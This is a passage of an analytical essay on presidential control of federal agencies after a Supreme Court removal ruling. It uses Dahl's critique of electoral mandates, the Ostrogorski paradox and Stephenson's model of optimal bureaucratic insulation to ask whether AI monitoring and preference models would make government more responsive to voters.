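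Roberts's reasoning about accountability closely follows Madison's chain. When officials use power badly, he wrote, the people know whom to blame, "and whom to fire", but only if somebody they elected is in charge. He also denied that insulation, the legal or practical protection of officials from a leader's direction, puts them above politics. In his view, it frees them from the president and leaves them more exposed to Congress. In support, he quoted Kagan's article, in which she wrote that successfully insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over it.

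The majority left open where executive power ends and how the ruling applies to specialised courts such as the Tax Court. It also suggested that the Federal Reserve might be different because of its history, and in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the job protection of the Reserve's governors. The Congressional Research Service adds that the ruling did not explicitly address "inferior officers", who work under a department head, and that it might also affect the job protection of ordinary civil servants. It expects that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of other commissions at will.

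### Where the power to dismiss runs out

The president has now won most of what he asked for, but the managerial problem Rozenshtein predicted remains, because a president can't dismiss anyone for conduct that nobody reports.

An official's expected loss from ignoring a president's policy is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. In an invented example, an official would lose the equivalent of $100,000 if dismissed, and the president has a one in 1,000 chance of finding out, so the expected loss is $100. Doubling the penalty would raise it to only $200, while a monitoring tool that increased the chance of discovery to one in ten would raise it to $10,000. A president who already has a great deal of power to dismiss therefore gains most from a greater ability to notice, and vice versa. After *Slaughter*, a president has full power to dismiss the FTC's commissioners but little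 ability to see what their staff are doing.

Kagan noticed this gap in 2001. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw had argued that Congress could democratically leave wide discretion to agencies because an elected president runs them. Kagan replied that even if the Constitution placed every official under the president's command, large areas of agency decision-making would remain beyond the president's direction in practice. No president could supervise so much regulation, she wrote, and presumably none would want to. Supporters of greater bandwidth can accept her objection and still be hopeful, because it is a practical one that better tools could weaken. On this view, the Court has repaired the legal part of Madison's chain, and AI might repair the rest.

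The arithmetic applies less fully to career staff, because most of them still have legal protection against dismissal and so have less to lose. That protection may be narrowing. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a concurring opinion in *Slaughter* that a 2026 regulation exposes "tens of thousands" more positions to an exception from it.

Better monitoring makes disobedience riskier whatever the reason for it. An official who delays a lawful policy out of laziness faces the same higher risk as one who refuses an unlawful order or reports an unwelcome fact. Monitoring therefore makes government answer better to voters only if the leader is able and willing to tell these cases apart.

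### Decisions that fall to people nobody elected

When a leader doesn't decide something, someone voters didn't choose usually does. It may be a career official or a political appointee, or in practice a contractor whose analysis the agency has no time to check, or a lobbyist who supplied a draft. As in the Carltona case, the power is just as great when someone else uses it.

*Humphrey's Executor* is a good example for supporters because the law protecting expert commissioners from politics protected a politician from the result of an election. William Humphrey was a former Republican congressman who joined the FTC in 1925 after failing to win a Senate seat. As Gorsuch tells it in *Slaughter*, his main qualification seems to have been party loyalty, perhaps along with close connections to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. He called the agency a publicity bureau for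 socialist propaganda. In 1932 voters elected Franklin Roosevelt, who wanted someone more sympathetic to his programme and dismissed Humphrey partway through his term. Humphrey sued, and his estate won the case.

But Roosevelt knew what Humphrey thought. The obstacle was legal, so more attention would not have helped. The supporters' argument about attention needs cases in which an official would readily have complied if anyone had asked. Such cases are probably much more common, and much less famous because the leader didn't notice them.

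The law also constrains unelected officials. An official who decides a disability claim applies rules that elected members of Congress voted for, and if the official applies them correctly, the decision already follows from an election. A president who intervened could make it more responsive only where the rules left room for judgment. On routine claims, then, *c* may be high, and extending the president's reach would add little. The argument is much stronger for powers such as the FTC's authority to forbid "unfair or deceptive" practices, because someone has to decide what that idea, which Roberts called startlingly abstract, means.

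### Promises that a government can't keep

A separate argument, which doesn't depend on blame, is that elections matter less when the winners can't do what they promised. Suppose two candidates disagree on ten policies, and the winner can carry out only two of their own. The election then decides two policies, although voters believed they were deciding all ten. If the government could carry out eight, the same votes would decide four times as many policies.

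Weak delivery also makes it harder for voters to learn which policies work. When a job-training programme fails, they need to know whether the idea was bad or the department never properly tried it. If most programmes fail because they were never properly tried, voters may abandon good ideas or give bad ones another chance.

Kagan quotes Hamilton's version of this argument, that a government "ill executed" must in practice be a bad government, whatever it may be in theory. Her own account of what presidents add begins with coordination. More than a dozen agencies shared responsibility for energy policy, for example, and only the president's authority extended over all the executive departments. A central office can find rules that contradict each other, and it can compare the risks that different agencies handle, which no single agency has much reason to do.

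She doubted that a corps of experts at some distance from the president, as Justice Stephen Breyer had proposed, could do this instead, because many of the choices involved aren't purely technical and the corps might become as rigid as the agencies it supervised. Besides coordination, she wanted what she called, following Hamilton, energy, meaning the ability to change policy across many fields at once, fairly quickly, when the country has a problem. A president who could attend to more would have more of this energy, though she acknowledged that it is welcome only when the policies are good.

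How much delivery would improve depends on what is causing the delay. If a programme takes 24 months to begin, with two spent on the leader's decision, 14 on the contract and eight on hiring, a tool that made the decision instant would save two months, about 8 per cent. It would save more if it also gave early warning of trouble with the contract and the leader could act on that warning. But where money, staff or a necessary statute is missing, better information would mostly help the leader learn about the failure sooner, not prevent it.

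The more serious difficulty is that voters also elect a legislature. Kagan explains that Clinton turned to the agencies largely because he wanted progress on domestic issues and faced a hostile Congress for most of his presidency. His supporters could reasonably say he was delivering what people had voted for. But his opponents had won elections too, and to them it looked like a president using regulation to get what Congress had declined to give him. Some voters may split their votes between the parties to slow the government down. Kagan reports research suggesting that only a small fraction of the public does this on purpose, though possibly enough to decide an election. When a president and Congress disagree, greater executive capacity makes government respond more to the presidential vote than to the congressional vote, and the delivery argument doesn't justify that preference.

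### The dissent, and Kagan's place in it

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented in *Slaughter*, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. She accepted that responsiveness and responsibility are valuable, but objected to placing them above everything else. She argued that continuity, so that an election doesn't replace every officeholder at once, and impartiality in applying the law are also constitutional values. Which of these values matters most depends on the office. She quoted the nineteenth-century justice Joseph Story, who feared that an unrestricted power to dismiss officers could turn all of them into "mere tools and creatures of the president".

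She also argued that the link between voters and the FTC had never been as weak as the majority suggested. A president already chose the FTC's chair, could influence its policies through the budget and could dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job. The agency's priorities had shifted under Presidents Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden. If so, voters' choice of president already influenced the FTC, and at-will dismissal adds less responsiveness than it would if the agency had been fully independent.

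Sotomayor argued that the Congress of 1789 decided only that a president did not need the Senate's consent to dismiss a department head. No version of the bill, she wrote, said that Congress could never limit the reasons for a dismissal. The House finally passed a vague clause about who would look after the department's papers if the president removed its head. Roberts replied that requiring consent and limiting the reasons are the same issue, because if dismissal is part of the executive power, Congress can't limit it in any way. Sotomayor supported her reading by quoting Saikrishna Prakash, a scholar whose work the majority cites, who had concluded that the decision of 1789 did not deny Congress the authority to modify the power.

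Madison's chain argument does not fully capture his views. In the same year, he said there might be strong reasons why the Comptroller of the Treasury, whose duties were partly judicial, should not serve at the president's pleasure. Roberts pointed out that Madison's proposal still allowed the president to remove the Comptroller. Hamilton had also written in Federalist 77 that the Senate's consent would be needed to "displace" officers, although scholars disagree about whether he meant removing them or replacing them.

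This dispute matters less to the question of responsiveness than the space it gets in the opinions suggests. Whether or not Madison's chain was law in 1789, it might work well or badly in a government of two million people. The history does weaken any claim that the founders equated accountability with dependence on the president. Several of them, including the two whom supporters quote most, seem to have thought such dependence suited some offices better than others.

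Although Roberts quotes Kagan against the side she joined, her vote was consistent with her earlier position on the question before the Court. In 2001 she accepted that Congress has broad power to insulate agencies from the president, and she preferred to leave such matters largely to Congress. She argued that when Congress gives a power to the head of an executive department without saying more, courts should usually assume that the president may direct how the official uses it. She expressly excluded the heads of independent agencies. Someone can believe that presidential control is usually good and still accept that Congress may sometimes choose against it.

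Her article and the dissent she joined differ more in emphasis. The article focuses on how a president can energise a sluggish bureaucracy, while the dissent focuses on what officials may do to please a president who can dismiss them. But she had already written that responsiveness to the general electorate is not the only test of good administration. The presidents she described also worked under limits that have since weakened, including the legal protection that the Court has removed.

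Gorsuch joined the majority but shared some of the dissenters' worry. He wrote that Congress may have given independent agencies the power to write rules and decide cases only because it believed presidents would not control them. Presidents now control them and can veto any bill to withdraw those powers, so Congress may need two-thirds of each house to recover what it gave away by simple majority. This is a problem for responsiveness because voters could elect a Congress that opposes these powers but cannot withdraw them.

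Sotomayor admitted that neither she nor the majority knew for certain whether the change would bring the responsiveness the majority promised. She took this as a reason to leave the choice to Congress and the president, who are accountable for it and can try something else if it fails.

### Voters have limited attention too

Most of this argument is about the relationship between the leader and officials. Greater executive capacity does not directly help voters judge the leader, and it may make accountability depend too heavily on their judgment.

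Suppose a voter spends 20 hours, a generous estimate, studying the president's record before an election. Spread over 30 major issues, that is 40 minutes each. If the president had personally shaped 3,000 issues, it would be 24 seconds each, and the voter would still have only one vote to cover them all. A president could then follow public opinion on the few issues that decide elections and do as they pleased on thousands of others. Kagan herself noted that any single regulatory issue will probably play only a small part in how the public rates a president.

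Supporters can fairly reply that voters have never studied everything a president does, and rely on journalists, rival politicians and interest groups to alert them to problems. A president who can't predict which of 3,000 decisions will cause a scandal has some reason to be careful with all of them. Greater capacity would also remove the common excuse that the president didn't know. James Iredell, who supported the Constitution in 1788, boasted that the president would be "personally responsible for everything". That has never been quite believable, because a president could follow only a few dozen issues. It would be more believable if the president's own system had cleared the decision and kept a record of it.

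That answer depends on outsiders being able to see the record. It also works better for harms that many people notice than for those that affect only a few. A president who adjusted the scoring of asylum claims would affect people who can't vote, and most voters would learn of the change only if someone told them.

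## Does winning an election tell a leader what to decide?

A party can win an election fairly even though, on each issue, most voters disagree with it. This puzzle is named after Moisei Ostrogorski, an early scholar of political parties, and Grandi (2014) dates it to 1902 in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*. In the example below, five voters care equally about three issues, and each votes for the party they agree with on most of them.

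| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| Voter 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| Voter 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Voter 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| **Majority** | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | X, 3–2 |

Suppose five voters choose between parties X and Y, which disagree on three issues. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each prefer Y's position on a different issue but still vote for X because they agree with it on the other two. Voters 4 and 5 agree with Y on all three and vote for Y. X wins by three votes to two, yet on each issue three of the five voters prefer Y's position.

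In the earlier formula for responsiveness, *a* was the chance that a leader agrees with most voters. Here *a* is zero, even though the leader won a fair election. Giving this leader more reach would make government match majority opinion less often, unless officials never matched it either.

Party X can still defend its right to govern. Voters 1, 2 and 3 would all reject Y's three positions if they had to vote on them as a single programme, because each dislikes two of the three. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) makes the general point that any method of deciding several issues has to balance majorities on single topics against majorities between whole programmes. Most voters preferred X's programme as a whole, but X can't say that most of them support any particular item in it, which is what a president claims when citing a mandate for a tariff.

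Following the majority on each issue can also be impossible. Grandi describes a related paradox in which three judges each reason consistently, but their majority votes contradict one another. The same can happen with a budget. Suppose one voter wants lower taxes and more spending, and accepts new borrowing. Another wants lower taxes, less spending and no new borrowing, and a third wants higher taxes, more spending and no new borrowing. Lower taxes, more spending and no new borrowing each win by two to one, but no government can deliver all three. Someone has to choose among them, which is a good reason to have a leader, but the votes don't determine which majority the leader should go against.

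*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) proves that when the issues don't constrain one another like this, there is always a compromise programme that sides with the majority on more than half of the issues and has at least as many supporters as opponents. In the table, a party that took Y's side on issues 1 and 2 and X's side on issue 3 would agree with four of the five voters on most issues. But it could find that programme only by learning what people think about each issue separately, and the ballots, three for X and two for Y, don't show that.

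### How common is the paradox?

The exact pattern in the table is rare. Gehrlein and Merlin (2021), in *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox*, calculate that with three issues and a large electorate its probability never reaches 2 per cent, and that with four issues it is nearly zero. They think it is very unlikely to be seen in a real vote of that size. So a president who decides thousands of matters is unlikely to be in the minority on all of them.

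An election winner can hold the minority position on most issues but not all. Mbih and Valeu (2016), in *La vulnérabilité de la règle de la majorité*, study this milder paradox, in which the verdict on a whole programme contradicts the verdict on most of its items. They find it in about 17 per cent of cases with three issues and many voters. After simulating up to 13 issues, they conjecture that the frequency approaches 27 or 28 per cent as the number of issues grows, at least when that number is odd. Their model treats every way of dividing voters among the possible sets of opinions as equally likely. The results suggest that the paradox doesn't require a very unusual arrangement of voters, but they don't predict how often it occurs in real elections, because real opinions cluster.

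Large majorities rule out the pattern in the table. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer cite a "Rule of 3/4", under which most voters can't be on the losing side of most issues if the winning side averages at least three-quarters of the voters. If more than half of the voters each hold the minority view on more than half of the issues, then minority views make up more than a quarter of all opinions (½ × ½), so the average majority must be below three-quarters. The average majority in the table is 60 per cent.

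The rule doesn't prevent the milder paradox. Two voters with the views XXY, one with XYX and two with XYY would elect X by three to two. The average majority is now 80 per cent because everyone agrees on issue 1, but most voters prefer Y's position on the other two issues.

### One vote and 3,000 decisions

Three yes-or-no issues allow eight combinations of positions, and 30 issues allow about a billion. For 3,000 issues, the number of combinations has 904 digits. A voter choosing between two candidates can give only two answers, which limits what anyone can infer from the result. This is not an objection to elections, since nobody needs a government that matches their views in every detail.

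The formula held *a* constant, but *a* will probably fall as a leader's reach grows, because voters' attention won't grow with it.

Suppose voters pay attention to 30 issues, and the winner of an election agrees with most voters on 70 per cent of them, partly because voters chose the winner with these issues in mind. On all other issues, the winner agrees with most voters half the time. A leader who decided only the 30 issues would match majority opinion on 21 of them, or 70 per cent. A leader who decided 3,000 issues would match it on those 21 and on 1,485 of the other 2,970, or 50.2 per cent overall. If officials matched majority opinion on 55 per cent of the 2,970 issues that voters ignore, voters would do better to leave those issues with the officials.

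Supporters of greater capacity can fairly dispute the assumption that a winner is as likely to disagree with most voters on ignored matters as to agree with them. A politician's opinions tend to be related, and people who chose a president for promising cheap energy may well like how that president would handle a pipeline permit they never hear about. If the winner agreed with most voters on 60 per cent of the ignored matters, the overall figure would be 60.1 per cent, comfortably above that of the same officials. The argument therefore depends on how well a leader's known positions predict what the public would think about unknown ones. They may predict it quite well for pipelines but hardly at all for subjects unrelated to the campaign.

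Even on issues that voters follow, a president need not aim to please most of them. If a president who won 51 per cent of the vote adopts a policy that 60 per cent of those supporters want and nobody else does, about 31 per cent of voters get their way. A president also has some reason to send federal grants to places where a few extra votes would matter most. A president with little time can do this only for large projects, but with a model that scored every grant application, the president could do it for small ones too.

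### Dahl's attack on the mandate

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, thought that virtually all claims to an electoral mandate had dubious grounds. On election night in 1980, the vice-president-elect, George Bush, called Ronald Reagan's victory a mandate for peace, freedom, prosperity and hope, among other things. Dahl (1988) points out in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency* that Reagan had won 50.9 per cent of the vote.

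He traces the idea to Andrew Jackson. In 1832 Jackson vetoed a bill to renew the charter of the Bank of the United States, and the Bank became the main issue in that year's presidential election. After he won, even his opponents privately saw the result as something like popular approval of his policy. This is about as good a case for a mandate as one could find, because voters had one prominent issue before them and knew where Jackson stood. Woodrow Wilson went much further in 1908, before he became president, writing that the president's was "the only national voice in affairs".

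The Supreme Court has used similar language. Rozenshtein quotes its statement in Seila Law v. CFPB (2020) that only the president and vice president are "elected by the entire Nation". He doesn't think this is a good argument for presidential control of the executive branch. Knowing who votes for a president doesn't show us what those voters have asked for.

Dahl breaks the theory of the mandate into four claims:

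1. An election gives the winner legal authority.
2. It reveals which candidate the largest group of voters preferred.
3. It reveals that a clear majority preferred the winner because of the winner's policies, and wants the winner to pursue them.
4. The president's policies should therefore prevail when the president and Congress disagree.

He accepts claims 1 and 2. Claim 3 might be false, and claim 4 depends on it.

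Checking claim 3 requires surveys that ask people why they voted as they did, not just a vote count. Researchers first used scientific surveys for an extended study of a presidential election in 1940. In Dahl's view, earlier presidents had no adequate evidence for their claims when they made them. Later presidents had evidence available, but they usually announced their mandates long before anyone had analysed it.

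The landslides of 1964 and 1972 are the best test, because a large majority did choose the winner. Dahl relies on the political scientist Stanley Kelley, who studied survey responses from both elections. Some of Lyndon Johnson's and Richard Nixon's major policies had the support of large majorities of the people who cared about those issues. But no more than 21 per cent of respondents gave any one of these policies as a reason to like the candidate or his party.

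People don't list every reason for a vote, so the 21 per cent figure probably understates how much policies mattered. A policy can also be popular without being the reason a candidate won. A president who carries out such a policy is responsive even if the claim of a mandate is unfounded, but the evidence that the policy is popular has to come from opinion surveys, not from the victory.

Some of Dahl's other evidence is weaker. He dismisses Nixon's mandate in 1968 because Nixon won only 43 per cent of the vote, and Reagan's in 1984 partly because Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives won 52 per cent. But a candidate who wins narrowly may still have public support on one dominant issue, and people may vote for a local Democrat they like without disliking the president's programme.

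Dahl concludes that an election gives both the president and members of Congress the authority and opportunity to try to get policies adopted by constitutional means. No elected leader, he writes, is "uniquely privileged to say what an election means". Presidents can still use every power the law gives them and argue that the public agrees with them, but they can't treat their victory as proof that it does.

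### Opinions the president never had

A preference model, which predicts what a president would decide, would stretch the idea of a mandate further. Rozenshtein says it would let a president have an "opinion" on everything. In one of his examples, the model would align a Federal Communications Commission decision on rural broadband with the president's public statements on infrastructure.

Suppose a voter chooses a candidate partly because the candidate promises to rebuild the country's infrastructure, and the candidate wins. The model processes that promise along with thousands of other remarks and predicts that the president would favour one way of sharing out broadband subsidies over another. Each step is reasonable, but neither the voter nor the president has ever considered how to share out the subsidies, so the prediction doesn't describe a preference that either of them holds.

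When Rozenshtein and Goldsmith discussed the boat strikes, Rozenshtein said he wasn't sure President Trump even had preferences on such matters. It is even less certain that a president has preferences about subsidy rules. If he has no view, a prediction of it can't be right or wrong until somebody asks him, and his answer may depend on who explains the question. A president who hears about wetlands from a home builder may answer differently from one who hears about them from a duck hunter. The model would then be predicting what the president would say after a particular briefing, and whoever built the model would have chosen that briefing, perhaps without noticing.

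Human aides routinely guess what a president would want, and few people think this makes their decisions illegitimate. As in the Carltona case, someone must answer for the decision, but nobody has to claim that voters asked for it. A model's predictions could be acceptable on the same terms, but they become misleading when a White House presents them as the will of the people.

Giving recent remarks more weight makes sense for predicting the president, but less sense for carrying out what voters chose, because voters could consider only what the candidate had said before the election. By the fourth year, the model might rely mainly on remarks made since then. Voters could still hold a president seeking another term accountable for those newer views, but only at the next election.

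A White House could instead train the model only on the platform it published before the election. The model's answers would then have a stronger claim to represent voters, but it could answer far fewer questions, because a platform doesn't cover most of what a government decides. A survey would be a more direct way to find out what the public thought about broadband subsidies, though many people would have no opinion.

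### Promises kept

Some decisions are clearly linked to an election because the winner promised them beforehand. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, collected more than 18,000 promises from over 50 election campaigns in 12 countries, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. They counted a statement as a pledge only if it was specific enough for a researcher to check later whether it had been fulfilled.

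Parties that entered government fulfilled a high proportion of their pledges, while parties that stayed out of office had substantially fewer of theirs fulfilled. Parties that governed alone had the highest fulfillment rates, with or without a majority in the legislature. In coalitions, a pledge was more likely to be fulfilled if the party that made it held the top office, or if another governing party had promised something similar. *Party Mandates and Democracy*, a book on what appear to be the same 12 countries, reports that governments act on most of their pledges in most countries, most of the time. Yet Thomson and colleagues cite an international survey in which, in 31 of 33 countries, more people disagreed than agreed that the politicians they elect try to keep their promises.

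This is good evidence that elections shape policy. Voters who read the winning party's programme would have learned a good deal about what the government was going to do. The evidence also gives some support to the case for giving leaders more control, since parties that didn't share the executive delivered more. But the parties that did share it were constrained by other parties with their own voters, not by officials whom the leader had no time to supervise.

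Some pledges would have come true whoever won, because they were uncontroversial or because both sides had made them. If, hypothetically, governing parties fulfilled 70 per cent of their pledges and 40 per cent of opposition pledges were also fulfilled, winning office would account for at most about 30 percentage points. Parties that expect obstacles may also promise less, which makes their record look better. A kept promise isn't necessarily popular. Party X in the table could keep all three of its promises and go against the majority each time.

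The number of campaign pledges is also a rough guide to how much reach a mandate could justify. The study found about 350 pledges per campaign, split among several parties. Even 100 pledges would exceed the few dozen major issues a president can follow, so a president who wanted to fulfill every promise might well need more bandwidth. A system that tracked a hundred published promises and warned the president when one had stalled would be tied to the election. But those promises would not guide most of the millions of decisions that a preference model could cover.

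### What officials can claim instead

Doubts about the president's mandate don't give officials a mandate. Goldsmith made this point to Rozenshtein, noting that voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy. If a president agrees with the public only half the time on obscure matters, officials may agree with it no more often.

Rozenshtein replied that one could see the democratic will as more complicated, and better reflected by a balance between the president, Congress and the bureaucracy than by the president alone. He also worried about policy swinging massively from one administration to the next. He didn't explain what entitles unelected officials to a place in that balance. The best answer is probably that they apply statutes, and that the mandate that matters is the statutes rather than the president's wishes.

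A statute usually needs the House, the Senate and the president to agree, so it draws on several elections with different electorates. People can read it, and opponents can argue against it before it passes. Legislators can also vote on issues one at a time. If each of the five voters in the table had a representative who voted as they would, the legislature would choose Y's position on all three issues, even with X in charge of the executive. Real legislatures do this imperfectly, since party leaders bundle issues together and every state has two senators whatever its population. Dahl warned that a policy adopted by constitutional means isn't necessarily what most citizens would prefer.

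Statutes can also remain in force long after the elections that produced them. Nobody voting today helped choose the Congress that created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914, and a law that has lost public support can survive because repealing it takes as much agreement as passing it did. When a statute is vague, an official who chooses how to read it has no more electoral backing for that choice than a president has, and often less.

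Where the law leaves room for choice, a campaign promise is a good reason to prefer one lawful reading over another. A position the president announced after taking office is a weaker reason, and one that a model inferred is weaker still. A president who campaigned on faster wetlands permits can reasonably tell the agency to use the quickest procedure the statute allows, but that promise is not evidence of whether a particular farmer's pond is a wetland.

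## Would a majority want its leader to control every official?

The earlier formula for responsiveness assumed that either the leader or officials made each decision, so responsiveness was always highest when whichever side agreed with voters more often made every decision. But a president and an agency often shape the same decision, each moving it part of the way towards what they want, which changes the result. Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, argues that most voters would be better off if presidents found it difficult, though not impossible, to change what an agency does.

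Stephenson, a Harvard law professor, starts from assumptions that strongly favor presidential control: presidents respond to voters and officials don't, officials have no special expertise, and following the majority is the only aim. He finds that partly insulating officials from the president still helps policy follow the majority, unless the president matches the majority perfectly, which is unrealistic.

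### Misses that don't cancel out

He places each policy on a line, for instance from strict to lax, and uses the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side, to represent the majority. The presidents in his account match the median voter on average, but any particular president's position differs from that voter's. Republican presidents are almost always more conservative than most of the electorate, and Democratic presidents are typically more liberal.

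He compares this to archery. One archer misses the bull's-eye by ten inches every time, half the time to the left and half to the right. Another always hits a spot two inches to the right of the bull's-eye. The first archer's arrows land on the bull's-eye on average, but each of the second archer's arrows lands closer to it.

In one of his invented examples, the median voter wants the Justice Department to spend 3 per cent of its enforcement budget on immigration cases. The department's career staff would spend 2 per cent, a Democratic president 1 per cent and a Republican president 5 per cent. Each party has an even chance of winning.

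| How far the president moves the department | Under a Democrat | Under a Republican | Average distance from 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2% | 2% | 1 point |
| One-third of the way | 1.67% | 3% | 0.67 points |
| All the way | 1% | 5% | 2 points |

Voters would rather give the staff complete control of the department than give it to the president, even though the staff are biased and ignore elections. Voters would do better still if the president could move the department only a third of the way from what the staff want to what the president wants.

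In a second example, the officials are much more biased. The median voter wants to allow 0.10 parts per million of a pollutant in the air, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wants 0.02. The president could want anything from 0.03 to 0.17. A fully independent agency would miss the voter's target by 0.08, while one under full presidential control would miss by 0.035 on average. If the president could move the agency only three-quarters of the way to the level he or she wants, the average miss would be 0.030, about 14 per cent less than under full control. The gain is smaller than in the first example because these officials are further from what voters want.

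### Attention as a form of insulation

In Stephenson's model, presidents use their time, attention and political capital to control agencies. He assumes that each further step requires giving up more than the last, because a sensible president gives up the least valuable activities first. Presidents therefore stop before they get everything they want from an agency, and those who disagree with it most end up furthest from what they want.

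Suppose the workplace safety agency wants no cancer deaths in some industry, whatever the cost. One president would accept one death a year and another would accept two. If controlling the agency takes little effort, policy allows two-thirds of a death a year under the first president and four-thirds under the second. If control takes twice as much effort, the figures are one-half and one. Both outcomes are then closer to what the agency wants, and the gap between them is smaller.

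A simplified version, with invented numbers, makes it easier to see what AI might change. Let *p* be the president's position and *b* the officials' position, both measured from the median voter, and let *i* be the degree of insulation, from 0 to 1:

policy = (1 − *i*) × *p* + *i* × *b*

Suppose presidents and officials both match the median voter on average and vary independently of each other. The president's variance, the average squared distance from the median voter, is 4, and the officials' variance is 1. If voters' loss grows with the square of the distance between policy and what they want, then:

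expected loss = 4 × (1 − *i*)² + 1 × *i*²

The loss is 4 with no insulation and 1 with complete insulation. It is lowest, at 0.8, when *i* = 0.8. A mixture does better than the officials alone because the president and the officials often miss in opposite directions.

If the officials also lean 2 units to one side, their part of the formula becomes 5 × *i*² (their variance of 1 plus the square of 2). With all the influence, they would produce a loss of 5, worse than the president's 4. The best *i* falls to 4/9, where the loss is about 2.2. Voters would still want these officials to have nearly half the influence, even though they would choose the president if they had to give all of it to one or the other.

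The formal model in Stephenson's appendix produces the same weighted average. In that model, the president's cost of moving officials is the square of the distance moved, multiplied by *i* ÷ (1 − *i*). At *i* = 0.8 that multiplier is 4. If AI cut it to 0.4, *i* would fall to about 0.29, and in the version with unbiased officials, voters' loss would rise from 0.8 to about 2.1. The effect on policy would be the same as repealing much of the officials' legal protection, without a legislature voting for it or a court striking anything down.

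The result depends on where insulation starts. On a subject the president has never heard of, *i* might be 0.98. If control took a tenth of the effort, *i* would fall to about 0.83 and voters would gain, because their loss would fall from 0.96 to 0.80. Much of government may be in this position, and Stephenson accepts that presidents may now have too little control in some areas. His argument therefore supports some increase in executive attention, but nothing ensures that the technology will provide only the best amount. If control took a hundredth of the effort, *i* would fall from 0.98 to about 0.33 and the loss would rise to 1.9, about twice its starting level.

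### How much insulation?

The best level of insulation from the president is lower when presidents are close to the median voter, when officials are badly biased, and when voters' opinions change quickly. Stephenson treats a change in circumstances like a change of opinion, so a sudden emergency is a reason for more presidential control, but not for total control.

He cites research showing that presidents of both parties are noticeably far from the median voter, that most agencies appear fairly moderate, and that voters' opinions change gradually. If this is right, the best level of insulation could be substantial. He calls the evidence, which is now at least 18 years old, inconclusive and says reliable data on agencies' leanings are scarce. The case for some insulation is much stronger than the case for any particular amount.

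How much control voters want the president to have also depends on who has already won. If the president's position is between theirs and the agency's, they want the president to have full control, because every move the president makes brings policy closer to them. If the president is on the same side of them as the agency but further away, they want the agency completely insulated. So voters have most reason to back a president who moves policy in the direction opposite to what people would expect, such as a conservative moving an even more conservative agency to the left.

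People who design an agency can't know which case will arise. In this model, presidents always do better when control is easier, so they have no reason to choose insulation, and someone has to set its level in advance. Laussel and Long (2019), in *Tying the Politicians' Hands*, treat a similar problem as one for the writer of a constitution, who must decide how much freedom to leave a future leader whose preferences the election won't fully reveal.

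### Objections to the averaging argument

Policy can't always be represented as a point on a line. In the previous section's budget example, the voters had no single policy that a majority preferred on every item, so it is unclear what target a president's policy should be compared with. Stephenson sets this problem aside, but points out that the argument works with any other target, such as the policy best for voters' welfare, as long as presidents vary around it and are right on average. A critic who thinks presidents are consistently biased in one direction would need a different model, though probably not one that favoured giving them more control.

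Supporters of presidential control sometimes argue that presidents' errors cancel out over time as the parties alternate in office. Stephenson concedes that voters who cared only about the long-run average would want maximum control. The long-run average may be nearly all that matters for some policies, such as the general deterrent effect of law enforcement, but not for most. For example, a family whose asylum claim fails under one president does not benefit when the next president is lenient to others.

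Errors can partly cancel if a president's influence outlasts their time in office. Officials who have absorbed some of one president's views still hold them under the next, and a mixture of two presidents' views is likely to be closer to the median voter's than either president's alone. This works only if each president can undo just part of what the last one did. A preference model would probably prevent it, because a new White House could replace the old model on its first day with one that carried nothing over. Policy would then jump each time the presidency changed hands.

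Voters could also make up for weaker insulation by watching the president more closely. In Stephenson's model, insulation and monitoring are partial substitutes, and both have drawbacks. Monitoring takes time away from everything else, and voters have little attention to spare, so insulation is valuable to them partly because it lets them watch the president less closely.

Presidents' time matters to voters too. If struggles with agencies keep a president from more useful work, Stephenson finds that voters may prefer total control or total independence, because either one ends the struggle. They might accept less responsive policy to end it. The illustration suggests that, short of these extremes, AI would not free the president's time. When the cost multiplier falls from 4 to 0.4, the president moves officials so much further that the total cost of moving them rises by about 28 per cent.

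The assumption that officials' positions are independent of the president's is probably the most fragile. If officials adopt the president's position, *b* equals *p*, and the loss is 4 at every level of insulation because averaging identical positions changes nothing. *Trump v. Slaughter* pushes the leaders of independent agencies toward the president's position by letting the president dismiss them at will. A preference model that had to approve every decision would do the same to the staff below them without any dismissals.

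### The boss who is too busy to interfere

Stephenson's argument would hold even if officials never learned anything. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, give a separate reason to limit a superior's attention: subordinates learn more when they expect to get their way.

The two economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look alike until someone investigates. At least one would be very bad, so neither wants to pick at random. Both can work to find out what each project would do. If the superior finds out, she picks the one she prefers. If only the subordinate does, she approves whatever he proposes because that is better than guessing or doing nothing, so he has real authority.

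Investigating is hard work, and a subordinate benefits from it only when his superior is too busy to overrule him. So the better informed he expects her to be, the less he investigates.

In a simplified version, let *E* be the chance that the superior is informed, and let the subordinate's effort, which is also his chance of being informed, be 1 − *E*. The superior gets 1 from her own choice, 0.8 from the subordinate's and nothing if neither of them knows anything. Before counting the cost of her own effort, her expected payoff is:

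*E* + (1 − *E*) × (1 − *E*) × 0.8

| Superior's chance of being informed | Subordinate's effort | Superior's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 |

A superior whose chance of being informed rises from 0.2 to 0.5 ends up slightly worse off. She has to be informed more than three-quarters of the time to do better than a superior who knows nothing and approves everything. At 0.9, she hardly needs the subordinate. If AI improves gradually, a president might therefore go through a period of knowing enough to discourage officials but not enough to replace them.

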